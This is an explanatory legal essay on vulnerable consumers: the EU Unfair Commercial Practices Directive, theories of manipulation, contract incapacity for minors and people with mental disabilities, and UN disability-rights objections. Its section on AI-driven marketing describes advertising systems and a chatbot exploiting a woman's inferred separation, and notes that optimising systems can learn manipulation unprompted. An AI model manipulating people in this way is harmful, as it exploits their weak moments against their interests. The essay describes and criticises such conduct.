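# Vulnerable consumers in law: named groups, personal circumstances and protection from manipulation

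## How consumer law judges a sale, and what manipulation is

Consumer law treats a vulnerable consumer as a buyer who needs more protection than the ordinary adult. Legislators have mostly identified such buyers by group: minors, people with mental disabilities, and sometimes old or infirm people. Many legal scholars, and the drafters of some recent statutes, think vulnerability depends instead on the decision, the moment and the relationship with the seller, so a healthy adult can be vulnerable one week and not the next. The disagreement matters more now that sellers can use software to infer a customer's current circumstances.

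In an invented case, a 41-year-old accountant in good health separates from her husband in March. She posts nothing about it, but over ten days she uses her phone to search for one-bedroom flats and family lawyers, and she starts scrolling after midnight. An advertising system infers the separation and labels her accordingly. The label is realistic, since *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) gives "recently divorced" as an example of the segments into which large platforms sort people. At 12.40 on a Thursday night she sees an advert for a year of "fresh start" coaching at €1,900. A chatbot answers her questions warmly and accurately and offers to spread the payments. She signs up, and by May she cannot think why she did.

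Nobody lied to her, and the price was on the page. She is not a minor, she has no mental disability, and nobody who knows her would call her gullible. Yet the European Commission regards this kind of selling as a problem. Its 2025 consultation on new consumer rules listed concerns including advertising that exploits personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). Her case raises the question of whom the law should treat as vulnerable, and by what test.

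### Practices, decisions and the average consumer

The EU's general law on unfair selling is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. It governs commercial practices, meaning any act, omission, conduct or communication by a trader that is directly connected to promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The definition expressly includes advertising and marketing. In the accountant's case, the choice of segment and hour, the chatbot's wording and the payment plan would all qualify.

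The trader must not distort the consumer's transactional decision, a term that covers more than the decision to buy. It includes whether, how and on what terms to purchase, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, and whether to use a right under the contract. A decision to do nothing also counts, so a failure to cancel in April is certainly a transactional decision. According to the British legal publication Local Government Lawyer, the EU's Court of Justice has read the term broadly enough to include the decision to enter a shop, and the Office of Fair Trading, then a UK consumer regulator, also gave it a wide meaning online. A click on an advert is therefore arguably a transactional decision too.

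Under Article 5 of the European Union's directive, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. First, the trader falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that honest traders in the field show towards consumers. Second, the practice materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. This means that it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The directive specifically classes misleading and aggressive practices as unfair, and an annex lists some that are unfair in all circumstances.

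The average consumer is an imagined person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under the directive's preamble, the test is not statistical, and national courts judge how this person would typically react. Where a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group instead. The wording of this rule could help the accountant, since a campaign for the newly separated is aimed at a group. It helps less if the software picked her individually, because the court then has no obvious group to use. A further rule covers groups that are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, none of which fits her.

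In *AI and Consumer Protection*, Terryn and Martos Marquez describe EU consumer law as based on a rational consumer with their own preferences, whom it protects mainly by providing more information. Scholars criticised this benchmark even before AI became a concern, for leaving out the ordinary biases in people's judgement. The accountant already had the information, so more terms and conditions at 12.40 in the morning would probably not have saved her €1,900. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asks legislators to update the benchmark's definition.

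They now have a chance to do so. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), that would repeal the UCPD and re-enact its substance (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The DFA would keep most of the UCPD's vocabulary. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, so the UCPD remains the law.

### Undoing a contract and forbidding a practice

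Suppose the accountant wants her money back. She would traditionally turn to contract law, which determines when an agreement is not binding. Many legal systems, for example, let minors withdraw from certain contracts. The judge in a contract case looks at one buyer and one agreement, and if the buyer wins, the agreement is no longer binding.

The European Union's directive, the UCPD, instead prohibits the practice itself. Article 3 leaves the validity, formation and effect of contracts to other law. Member states must let competitors or consumer bodies with a legitimate interest take the practice to a court or an authority, which can order the trader to stop, or forbid a practice that has not yet begun, without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader meant any harm. The original directive could therefore end the midnight campaign but leave the accountant still paying her instalments.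 A 2019 amending directive narrowed that gap by requiring member states to give harmed consumers their own remedies, including termination of the contract where relevant.

The distinction between contract law and the law of selling practices matters to every proposal about vulnerability. If buyers can undo a contract because they were having a bad week, sellers bear a risk on each sale that they may have had no way of knowing about. If a bad week matters only to whether a selling method is lawful, sellers can remove the risk by changing the method. A test of vulnerability that is too loose for contract law may therefore be acceptable in the law of selling practices.

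### Manipulation as hidden influence

Whether the coaching sale was manipulative depends on what manipulation is. Legal writers on online selling often start from the work of the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose *Online Manipulation* (2019) treats it as hidden influence. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), applies the idea to information technology. In that setting, a manipulator covertly uses the technology to influence someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Hiddenness is essential on this account because someone who knows about an influence can take it into account, discount it or resent it, and still make their own decision.

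Lex Zard's doctoral thesis, *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion and deception with the example of a university teacher who wants students back in the classroom during the pandemic. If the teacher argues that discussion flows better in person, that is persuasion, because the students can weigh the reasons and still stay at home. If the university marks students absent when they join online without medical evidence, that is coercion, because it openly removes the acceptable alternative. If the teacher announces such a policy when the university has not adopted one, that is deception, because the students act on a false belief.

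On this account, deception always counts as manipulation because the falsehood is hidden, but manipulation does not require a falsehood. The same teacher, selling a car, opens with an inflated price so that the next one feels like a bargain. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, because people's estimates drift towards the first number they see. The buyer sees every price but does not notice how the first one affects their judgement. Similarly, the accountant knew she was looking at an advert and that the company wanted her money, but she did not know that a system had chosen her, and perhaps the time to show it, because of what it had inferred about her marriage.

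Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional. Zard also requires an intention to influence, but not an intention to hide anything. It is enough that the influencer "intended or disregarded" that some aspect of the influence stayed hidden. Zard adapts this idea from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who describes manipulation as careless influence. Zard's example is a friend or partner who makes someone feel bad about themselves to get something done, without ever deciding to conceal the tactic. The definition in Zardiashvili's thesis is a little stricter, because the influencer must be aware that the method is likely to exploit a weakness, though elsewhere the thesis uses the phrase "expected awareness". The choice of definition could decide whether a company manipulated anyone if it told its software to maximise sales and never asked how.

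Manipulation in this sense must also succeed. Zard distinguishes it from manipulative practices, which are attempts, and which are more manipulative the more likely they are to exploit a weakness. The distinction is useful because success is hard to prove. The accountant might have bought coaching anyway. A regulator applying the UCPD can mostly ignore that question, because it only has to show that distortion is likely and doesn't have to prove the trader's intention. But the outcome then depends on whose decision must be likely to be distorted. Ordinarily that person is the average consumer, who is assumed to be well-informed and circumspect at any hour.

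Not all philosophers think manipulation must be hidden. Some define it as trickery, others as pressure, and some point to open influence that still seems manipulative, such as a blatant guilt trip. Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer that someone who notices the guilt trip and gives in either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on a bad reason. This answer stretches the meaning of coercion a long way. The trickery and pressure accounts are also closer to the UCPD's categories, since its misleading practices resemble trickery and its aggressive practices include undue influence, the use of a position of power to apply pressure. The idea of hidden influence is most useful for cases that fit neither category well, such as an accurate offer made politely at a well-chosen time.

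### How AI-driven marketing works

In AI-driven marketing, AI systems choose the audience, timing, price, wording or interface, or talk to the customer. It starts with data, and Zard's list includes posts and likes, search history, browsing, location, and even keystrokes and mouse movements.

The system uses the data to build a profile, an automated inference about a person's traits, state or likely behaviour. In the best-known example, which predates current AI, the American retailer Target made headlines in 2012 for a "pregnancy prediction" score. The company had studied what customers bought after telling it they were pregnant, found other customers with the same pattern, and sent them material about nappies. Advertising platforms sell a general form of the technique as "lookalike" audiences. Keeping quiet therefore gives little protection. The accountant told nobody online about her separation,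 but the system could infer it because she had begun to behave like people who had disclosed theirs.

Advertisers then choose whom to reach and when. When someone opens a page that has space for an advert, software acting for the publisher offers the space on an exchange, software acting for advertisers bids for it, and the winner's advert appears almost as the page loads. A bid can depend on the person's profile, the time of day, or an item they left in a shopping basket last week.

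The system then chooses what the person will see. Terryn and Martos Marquez describe sellers who vary the offers, the layout, the colour of the "buy" button and the default method of payment. Some systems also try to find the reserve price, the most that a given customer is able or willing to pay. Until recently, systems chose from adverts that people had written. A language model can write a new advert for each segment or, like the accountant's chatbot, hold a conversation and adjust to the replies.

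In the last step, clicks, purchases and abandoned baskets return to the system as feedback, and it does more of whatever worked. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how manipulation can enter here without anyone designing it. If influencing people in some way raises the score on which developers train a system, the system has an incentive to do it. For example, a recommender built to hold attention might lead viewers into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have already put time into. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may lack the data or capacity to find it, but a system that optimises over many interactions has more opportunity to find it than one that optimises for a single click.

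So quite possibly no employee of the coaching company ever decided to target newly separated people. The software may have learned that a gentle message after midnight sells well to people with a certain search history. The industry's own figures are a poor guide to how well such systems find and use weak moments in practice. Zard cites an industry-funded estimate that behavioural adverts draw five to ten times as many clicks as other targeted adverts, but notes growing evidence to the contrary.

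### Four positions on the accountant

Under the labelled approach the accountant gets no extra protection, because she belongs to no group named in law. The situational approach would protect her because of the separation, the hour and what the seller's system had inferred about her. One version of it, layered vulnerability, treats each of these factors as adding to the others. Terryn, Martos Marquez and others who hold the digital vulnerability view would call her vulnerable even in a good week, since they think data-driven markets make nearly every online consumer vulnerable. The fourth position is that legislators should prohibit certain selling methods, whoever the consumer is. The proposed DFA would do much the same, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, by prohibiting every trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

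## Minors and people with mental disabilities in contract law

Contract law contains the oldest form of the labelled approach. Judges have long released two groups from their contracts, the young and those whom older sources call insane. Textbooks treat both under the heading of incapacity, but the rule for minors came to depend on age, while the rule for people with mental disabilities came to depend on what the person understood about the particular transaction and, in some countries, on what the other party knew.

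### Roman guardians and a law against cheating the young

Roman law gave guardians to people who were not under the authority of a head of family but supposedly could not look after their own affairs. *The Law of Guardian and Ward* (2020) lists four classes: people under age, women, spendthrifts and the insane. Children below puberty and women came under guardianship (*tutela*), and spendthrifts and insane people under curatorship (*cura*). The list included adult women, which shows that a person's legal class could be a poor guide to their ability to judge a bargain.

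Young people between puberty and 25 had full legal capacity, so they could buy, sell and borrow, and people cheated them. The *lex Laetoria*, a Roman statute of about 200 BC, protected them without removing that capacity. According to a dictionary summary quoted in *A Papyrus of the Drusilla Lawsuit and Its Impact on Roman Law* (Erdődy 2020), the bargain was valid in principle, but a young buyer defrauded by the seller had a defence if sued for payment. Anyone could also sue a person who had exploited a young buyer's inexperience. *The Legal Sources of Lex Laetoria* explains that the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, later added other remedies, including one that restored the young person's original position.

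The rule therefore applied only if somebody had deceived the young person. Anyone could sue, much as a consumer body today can take a trader to court without producing a victim. Over time, protection came to depend largely on age instead of deception. From the late second century AD, magistrates regularly appointed a curator for everyone between puberty and 25, and from 324 a man of twenty or a woman of eighteen could obtain early majority by proving good character.

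### Void contracts, voidable contracts and the age line

A void contract never has any legal effect, so the protected person cannot enforce it against the seller even if the bargain was good. A voidable contract stands until the protected person sets it aside, so she can keep a deal that suits her, and the seller must perform it.

Voidness follows from the theory that a contract requires "the assent of two minds", a US Supreme Court view that Williston quotes in *Lunatics Transactions Void*. On that theory, a person who understood nothing never agreed to anything. Where a statute makes a contract void for lack of capacity, as in India, a court cannot enforce it even on grounds of fairness, according to a judgment on the case-law database Indian Kanoon. Voidability is better suited to protection because it lets the person the rule is meant to help choose whether to keep the contract.

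English law makes most contracts with minors voidable. Varney explains in *Redefining Contractual Capacity* that the minor can escape the contract but the adult cannot, even if the adult honestly believed the minor was over 18. The main exception is for necessaries, the goods and services that a minor actually needs. Without it, few sellers would give a minor credit for food or lodging. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a Savile Row tailor sued a Cambridge undergraduate, who was a minor, for clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student already had plenty of clothes. The same waistcoats might have been necessaries for a student with few clothes, so even this rule about age depends partly on circumstances.

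Nearly all European countries set full contractual capacity at 18 (Scotland, at 16, is an exception), and each country upholds some contracts made by younger people, according to teaching material from Maastricht University. Under the German Civil Code, anything a child under seven agrees to is void (sections 104 and 105 in the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*). A child aged seven to seventeen has limited capacity and needs a parent's consent unless the transaction brings only a legal benefit. Accepting a gift normally needs no consent, but buying something does, however cheap it is, because the buyer takes on a duty to pay.

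A teaching case from the University of Trier illustrates the German rules. An eight-year-old buys an mp3 player for €25 without his parents' knowledge. His parents want a refund but intend to keep the player to punish the seller. The purchase needs their consent, but the civil code makes an exception for pocket money, so the sale is valid if they gave him the €25 to spend as he liked. Otherwise, if they refuse consent, the seller must return the money and the family must in principle return the player. For a six-year-old, the sale would be void regardless of where the money came from.

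### What the other party knew: the English rule

In Varney's account, the thirteenth-century jurist Bracton, under Roman influence, treated contracts as void when made by adults who did not understand them. Critics objected that this invited fraudulent claims, because proof of incapacity was enough to defeat the other party. By *Beverley's Case* (1603), English judges had taken the opposite view, that no adult could escape a contract by pleading his own incapacity. The change coincided with the growth of trade. In *Molton v Camroux* (1848), the judges relaxed the rule for cases where the other party had known of the incapacity.

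The modern rule comes from *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892). A lender sued a man who had signed a promissory note as surety for someone else's debt. The jury found that he was insane when he signed, but made no finding about whether the lender knew. The Court of Appeal held that the contract was voidable only if he proved both that he was so insane when he signed that he did not know what he was doing, and that the lender knew he could not understand it.

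A buyer with severe dementia who seems well to the seller is bound by the contract. This fits the general principle that people are bound by what they appear to intend. In *Incapacity*, McKendrick describes a conflict between protecting people with limited capacity and protecting those who deal with them in good faith, and finds that modern law increasingly favours the latter.

In *Archer v Cutler* (1980), a New Zealand court tried to give people who lacked mental capacity more protection. It held that their unfair contracts could be set aside even if the other party did not know of the incapacity. The signs of unfairness included a price well below market value and a lack of independent legal advice. In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, rejected this approach. It held that if a person who lacked capacity had appeared sane, the contract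 could be set aside for unfairness only where there had been the kind of fraud that would also release a sane person.

The UK Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Dunhill v Burgin* (Hale, 2014). In 1999 a motorcycle hit Mrs Dunhill as she crossed a dual carriageway, and she suffered a severe head injury. She settled her claim at court in 2003 for £12,500, although her later advisers valued it at more than £2 million and the other side's advisers at about £800,000. The trial judge thought she had been capable of deciding whether to accept the offer. Hale rejected that approach because it would mean that bad legal advice could give a person capacity by making the decision look simple. The court instead considered whether Mrs Dunhill could have conducted the claim she really had, and both sides accepted that she could not.

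Hale also said that the common law generally judges capacity "in relation to the decision or activity in question and not globally", an approach now confirmed in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if, at the relevant time, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make the particular decision. The test still contains a label, since the person must have an impairment, but an impairment alone does not establish incapacity.

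In the same judgment Hale restated the 1892 rule to cover a party who "ought to have known" of the incapacity. Her remark has been influential, although the decision did not depend on it. Court rules made the settlement invalid without a judge's approval, whatever the other side knew. Whalan (2025), in *Furley Page LLP v KFL*, relied on the remark in a dispute over £71,850.64 in unpaid legal fees. The solicitors had taken on an 87-year-old barrister as a client about two months after doctors diagnosed him with dementia. The firm argued that only actual knowledge of his incapacity would count, and the judge disagreed.

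The evidence in that case shows that capacity is tested for a particular act at a particular time. The court had to consider whether the barrister could understand the nature, terms and effect of his contract with the solicitors on 4 October 2020. A psychiatrist who examined him that November thought that, with suitable support, the barrister could still make a will and revoke his powers of attorney. By the following April, the same psychiatrist thought the barrister could not contract for ongoing services, even for his own home care, because he could not remember what care he needed. The psychiatrist's report on the November examination also expressed serious concerns about the barrister's "susceptibility to influence", which suggests that a person can understand a decision well enough to have capacity and still be easily influenced.

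### Understanding and self-control: the American rule

American courts historically disagreed about how much the other party's good faith mattered. *Ignorance And Good Faith Of The Other Party*, from an old handbook by Clark, reports that some states let an insane person cancel a fair contract even if the other party had no idea of the illness. Most did not allow this once performance had gone too far to reverse. An insane person who canceled a fair contract usually had to return what he had received or its equivalent. Page, in *Restoration Of Consideration*, considered this duty the widest difference from the law on minors, whom American courts often treated more leniently.

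Section 15 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, separates two kinds of impairment caused by a mental illness or defect. The condition can be temporary, as CALI's *Incapacity Defenses* explains. A person can cancel a contract if the condition left them unable to understand the nature and consequences of the transaction in a reasonable manner, even if the other party did not know of the condition. A person who understood the transaction but could not act reasonably in relation to it can cancel only if the other party had reason to know of the condition. The section limits cancellation if the terms were fair, the other party did not know of the condition, and undoing the contract would now be unjust.

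The provision about acting reasonably has no counterpart in the English rule. It owes much to *Ortelere v Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), which concerned a New York teacher on leave with a mental illness. She chose the pension option that paid the most during her life and left nothing to her husband, and she died about two months later. Her detailed, sensible questions to the pension board showed that she understood her options. But because the board knew or should have known that she was ill, New York's highest court ordered a new trial, at which her husband could try to show that the illness had prevented her from making a reasonable choice.

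LexPlug's *Farnum v. Silvano* summarizes a Massachusetts case in which the court applied the same section. A 90-year-old woman had sold her house to the 24-year-old who mowed her lawn for little more than half its value. The court held that a lucid interval may be enough for making a will, but that a person making a contract must also understand the consequences and be able to act reasonably. It let the seller's side cancel the sale. The low price alone did not decide the case, but it was useful evidence of how badly her judgement had failed.

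One part of American law still relies on a label alone. If a court has already declared someone incompetent, CALI explains, that person's contracts are void, and no one has to investigate what the person understood when making them.

### A date of birth and a state of mind

The two traditions can give odd results when compared. In England a 17-year-old who understands a phone contract can often walk away from it, while a 40-year-old who understands none of it may have to pay because she seemed to the shop to understand it. McKendrick finds such differences hard to justify and attributes them to "historical accident rather than rational development". Hale mentions the practical defence that a child is much easier to recognise than an adult who lacks capacity. That is less true online, where the seller sees an account and perhaps a date of birth, which a child can make up.

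Fixed ages are also easier to apply. In the barrister's case, the solicitors had commissioned four capacity assessments, and a psychiatrist for the other side produced three reports, one of which answered 123 separate questions. No court could do that for every disputed coaching course. But the law on mental incapacity has long required this kind of inquiry, so part of the law protecting named groups already depended on whether the person could make the particular decision. Under section 105 of the German Civil Code, anything a person agrees to while unconscious or temporarily mentally disturbed is void, even if they have no lasting condition.

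These rules would not get the accountant her €1,900 back. In England her claim would fail at the start because she knew what she was buying, although a seller whose software had inferred her separation might struggle to claim it did not know her state. The German provision on temporary disturbance is for conditions far more serious than a bad fortnight. She would come closest under the American rule about acting reasonably, but a separation is not the mental illness or defect that rule requires. She would have a better chance under the contract law doctrines of undue influence and unconscionable bargains, which do not require a diagnosis.

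### Article 12 and the case against capacity tests

The strongest objection to these rules comes from disability rights. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity and ensure their equal right to control their own financial affairs.

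*General comment No. 1 (2014)* of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, for example by making a contract. Mental capacity is a person's decision-making skill, which varies between people and situations. The Committee says that a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, must never be a reason to deny legal capacity.

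The Committee therefore rejects all three approaches that states have used to remove legal capacity from people with disabilities. A "status" approach removes it because of a diagnosis, an "outcome" approach because the person made a decision with bad consequences, and a "functional" approach because the person cannot understand or weigh the relevant information. English judges and legislators have been refining the functional approach. The Committee objects that assessors apply it in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities. It also objects that the approach assumes an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works, and then takes away a basic right when the person fails the assessment.

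The Committee wants support to replace such tests. A person might choose someone she trusts to help with certain decisions, or state her wishes in advance, and a bank might have to explain its products in an understandable format. She can refuse the help. If nobody can establish what she wants even after significant efforts, others must follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of deciding what is good for her. The Committee also wants safeguards against undue influence by supporters, including deception and manipulation, but insists that the safeguards respect the person's right "to take risks and make mistakes".

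The general comment calls for the abolition of guardianship and similar regimes, in which a substitute makes decisions for a person. The original text described these regimes by three features: the person loses legal capacity, someone other than that person can appoint the substitute, and the substitute decides by the person's supposed best interests. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* later widened the description by changing "and" to "or", so that any one feature is enough.

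Varney thinks that contract law can keep a defence of incapacity. She starts from Michael Bach's view that the defence is compatible with Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities if anyone can use it and the law does not equate incapacity with disability. People with disabilities may still use the defence, or have it used against them, more often than others, which could amount to indirect discrimination. Varney answers that the Convention also aims to protect people from exploitation, so the difference can be justified if the law pursues that aim by objective and reasonable means. She adds that somebody who could not understand a transaction hardly exercised autonomy by entering it.

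Her most persuasive point concerns people who sign without any support. The Committee describes at length how support should work, but offers little to a person who has already signed a ruinous contract alone, without understanding the terms or realising that they needed help. Undue influence and unconscionability do not fully protect such a person, who may again have to prove that the other party knew of their condition. Proving that they had no idea what they were doing may also destroy their credibility as a witness to what the other party did.

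A voidable contract seems much easier to reconcile with Article 12 than guardianship or a void contract, because it lets the person decide again. Guardianship takes decisions away from her in advance, and a void contract disregards her wishes even if she likes the bargain. The drawback of voidable contracts is that a seller who fears cancellation may refuse to deal with people who appear to be disabled. The reply to the Committee is weaker for the Mental Capacity Act than for the common-law defence, because the Act requires an impairment of the mind or brain and so does not apply to everyone in the same way.

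Varney would also change the defence itself, so that judges look beyond the claimant's medical condition and treat the other party as knowing of the incapacity if the circumstances should have alerted them to it. Grossly one-sided terms could trigger the inquiry, but she would also require some flaw in the bargaining process, such as a lack of independent advice. Canadian courts already accept a version of this test. Incapacity would still be required under her proposal, but much of the argument would be about the circumstances of the sale.

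A US proposal would instead narrow the defence. In an article reviewed on Jotwell, Scott, a law school dean, argues that the current defence harms the disability rights movement and should be available only to people whom a court has already declared incompetent and placed under full guardianship. This would spare everyone else an inquiry into their mental health, but it would remove protection from people like the teacher in *Ortelere*. It would also make the defence depend on guardianship, the institution that the UN Committee most wants to abolish.

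Legislators have begun to replace guardianship, but the Committee has not always been satisfied with the results. Andorra's Act 30/2022 lets courts establish "curatorship" as a form of support for people who need it. The Committee expressed concern about those provisions and recommended that the state review them, according to observations compiled by the International Disability Alliance. The Committee was still critical in 2025, when it criticised Kiribati because a lack of support left people relying on decisions that their families and others made for them, according to a later compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

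Spain's Law 8/2021 abolished guardianship for adults with disabilities and also changed contract law. A person who has formal support measures but signs a contract without using them when she needed to can cancel it herself. Her supporter can also cancel it, but only if the other party knew about the support measures or took unfair advantage of her disability.

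## Named vulnerable groups in consumer law

Consumer law uses some of the same labels as contract law, but for a different purpose. In contract law, the label applies to a real buyer and helps decide whether her contract binds her. Under Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), a court considers how the average child, or the average person with dementia, would probably react to a sales practice, rather than how the average consumer would. It does not need to find that any child bought anything. The rule also takes away nobody's power to make contracts, so the UN disability committee's criticism of capacity tests largely does not apply to it.

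The European Union's directive took its imaginary typical consumer from advertising cases, in which, according to its preamble, the Court of Justice had found it necessary to consider the effect on such a consumer. Legislators adopted this standard in 2005 and added protection for people whose characteristics make them "particularly vulnerable". The legal scholar Eleni Kaprou has examined the drafts and finds their concept of the vulnerable consumer more sophisticated than the "diluted version" that became law.

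### Article 5(3), condition by condition

Suppose a company sells a memory-training app for €240 a year and advertises it on an ordinary news site with the line "Nine in ten members feel sharper within a month". This is true, because nine in ten members said so in a survey. Most readers ignore the advert. People who have just learned that they have early dementia are more likely to read it as a promise that the app will hold off the disease, and some of them subscribe.

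Article 5(3) of Directive 2005/29/EC applies when a company's practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour "only" of a clearly identifiable group. If an advert also misled ordinary readers, a court could condemn it under the general test instead. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, explains that the likely effect must be more than negligible. The rule applies even if the company reached a vulnerable group, such as people with dementia, by accident.

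She doubts that any such group is "clearly" identifiable, since nobody can say exactly when childhood ends or old age begins. It can also be hard to tell whether a practice affects only the group. For example, a chocolate advert with cartoon characters might work mainly on children or on anyone who likes chocolate. Personalised marketing makes this condition even harder to apply. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, warn that it may create new vulnerabilities in individuals, who need not form a group.

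The group must be vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and vulnerable to the particular practice or product. A man with early dementia may be vulnerable to an advert for a memory app but capable of buying a garden hose. The British law firm Browne Jacobson reports a similar example from the UK regulator's guidance, in which people with eating disorders may be particularly vulnerable to certain claims. So even the named-group approach takes some account of the decision, protecting people with dementia only from adverts that their condition makes harder for them to judge.

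The trader must also have been reasonably able to foresee the effect. Ondrejová, following the Commission's guidance, says traders need only take reasonable measures, because a few people will misunderstand even the most honest advert. The app company might plausibly say in its first month that it never thought of dementia, but it could no longer say so by the third month, after a dozen calls from customers' daughters.

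If these conditions are met, the court judges the practice from the viewpoint of the average member of the group. If the group is people with dementia, for example, the standard is neither the most confused member nor an unusually capable one. Only the viewpoint changes, so the trader must still have fallen short of professional diligence.

Article 5(3) allows the "common and legitimate advertising practice" of making exaggerated statements or statements not meant to be taken literally, so the app could promise that "your brain will thank you". Ondrejová cites a 2003 Court of Justice judgment for the point that even a vulnerable consumer is not a fool, and would not conclude from the slogan "eat your apples" that doctors are unnecessary. She accepts that the allowance is harder to apply when a person's weakness affects their ability to recognise exaggeration, but thinks that without it adverts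 would resemble the leaflets in medicine packets.

### Practices aimed at a group

Article 5(2)(b) covers practices aimed at a particular group, whether or not the group is vulnerable and regardless of what the trader could foresee. In an example from the Commission's 2009 guidance, reproduced by EU Monitor, a court assessing a ringtone advert for teenagers would consider how the average teenager in the group would probably react. If the memory app's advert moved from the news site to a page for patients of memory clinics, Article 5(2)(b) would apply and Article 5(3) would hardly matter.

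The rule can also work against the consumer. An advertiser selling accounting software to accountants may assume a good deal of knowledge, because the average member of that group has it.

The directive's annex, a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, contains a stricter rule for children. It bans adverts that directly exhort children to buy a product, or to persuade their parents or other adults to buy it for them. The ban applies regardless of how the average child would respond or whether the advert is likely to distort children's behaviour. According to the preamble, it does not prohibit all advertising to children.

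Even when the law names children as a protected group, a court has to decide whether an advert addresses them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in 2013 in a case about the online fantasy game *Runes of Magic*. The publisher had urged players to grab a bargain and improve their characters' armour and weapons. The court inferred from the informal "du" and the youthful slang that the advert was aimed mainly at children, and held it unlawful. This was a matter of judgement, since plenty of adults also play fantasy games and use slang.

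The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, adopted a similar approach two decades before the UCPD. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency considers whether a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point that matters to the purchase. If the practice "affects or is directed primarily to a particular group", the agency judges what is reasonable from that group's perspective. Its examples include terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, and doctors, whose knowledge the agency takes into account when it judges prescription drug adverts addressed to them.

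Unlike Article 5(3), the American rule does not list the weaknesses a group must have, so newly separated people could count as a group under it. It would still not help the accountant much, because the statement concerns deception and the coaching company told her nothing false.

### Sick people, mourners and salami

Many of the cases Ondrejová collects are Czech. In two 2014 judgments on adverts that promised cures, the Czech Supreme Administrative Court held that where an advert targets sick people, the authorities must allow for their weaker critical judgement and greater credulity. The court had no doubt that the average person with a given illness is more likely than the average healthy person to believe a claim about curing it. Treating sick people as a vulnerable group therefore gave them the protection that supporters of such labels want, without a medical report on any individual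 reader.

The reasoning also shows how the two rules overlap. The Czech court referred to the advert's target group, which is the language of Article 5(2)(b), while its remarks about critical judgement and credulity belong to Article 5(3). Under either rule, the court would have taken the viewpoint of a sick person.

Ondrejová also cites a 2015 judgment of the same court to support the claim that people arranging a loved one's funeral are less able to make decisions. She classes bereavement as an infirmity. However, most mourners are healthy and will be able to assess prices again within months, so this puts a temporary circumstance in a category for lasting traits.

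In a third case, from 2014, Prague's Municipal Court dealt with a trader who had promised three large salamis and a large neck of pork as presents to people who came to a sales demonstration, and then did not deliver them. The court found that such a promise could by itself lead a consumer into a decision he would not otherwise have made, and added that people at these events are largely capable of believing completely unrealistic arguments. Ondrejová lists the case under age because traders aim such events at older people, though the court's remark is better explained by the event than by the age of the audience.

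In 2013 and 2014, the same court described online shoppers as more cautious than people in ordinary shops. That description is hard to reconcile with what sellers can now use software to infer about a customer.

The Court of Justice has said less on the point. Two of its rulings that Ondrejová cites on vulnerable buyers concern other laws. The 1989 ruling is about doorstep sales of educational material to people trying to catch up on their schooling. The 2013 ruling, about a Ryanair passenger stranded abroad, was decided on the rights of air passengers.

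### The Commission's 2021 guidance

On 17 December 2021 the European Commission adopted new guidance on the UCPD, replacing a staff document from 2016. According to Ondrejová, the guidance treats the grounds in Article 5(3) as "indicative only" and as covering "a wide range of situations". The law firm Wiggin (2022) notes that it also describes vulnerability under the UCPD as "dynamic and situational", meaning that the same consumer can be vulnerable in one setting and not in another. The Commission took this view particularly with online persuasion in mind.

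On this reading, the three categories in Article 5(3) are examples, so an authority could treat newly separated people as a vulnerable group without fitting them into one of the categories. It would still need an identifiable group and a foreseeable effect.

Ondrejová thinks the Commission is wrong about the law. Article 5(3) protects people who are vulnerable "because of" the listed grounds, without adding "for example". The UCPD also aims at full harmonisation, so member states generally may not go further than its text, and she argues that national courts should not do so through interpretation either. Guidance is soft law and cannot change a directive. She would therefore exclude financial distress, unemployment, social status and digital vulnerability as independent grounds.

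Recital 19 in the preamble gives the Commission some support too. It refers to "certain characteristics such as age, physical or mental infirmity or credulity", and "such as" normally introduces examples. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so Ondrejová probably has the stronger argument on wording alone.

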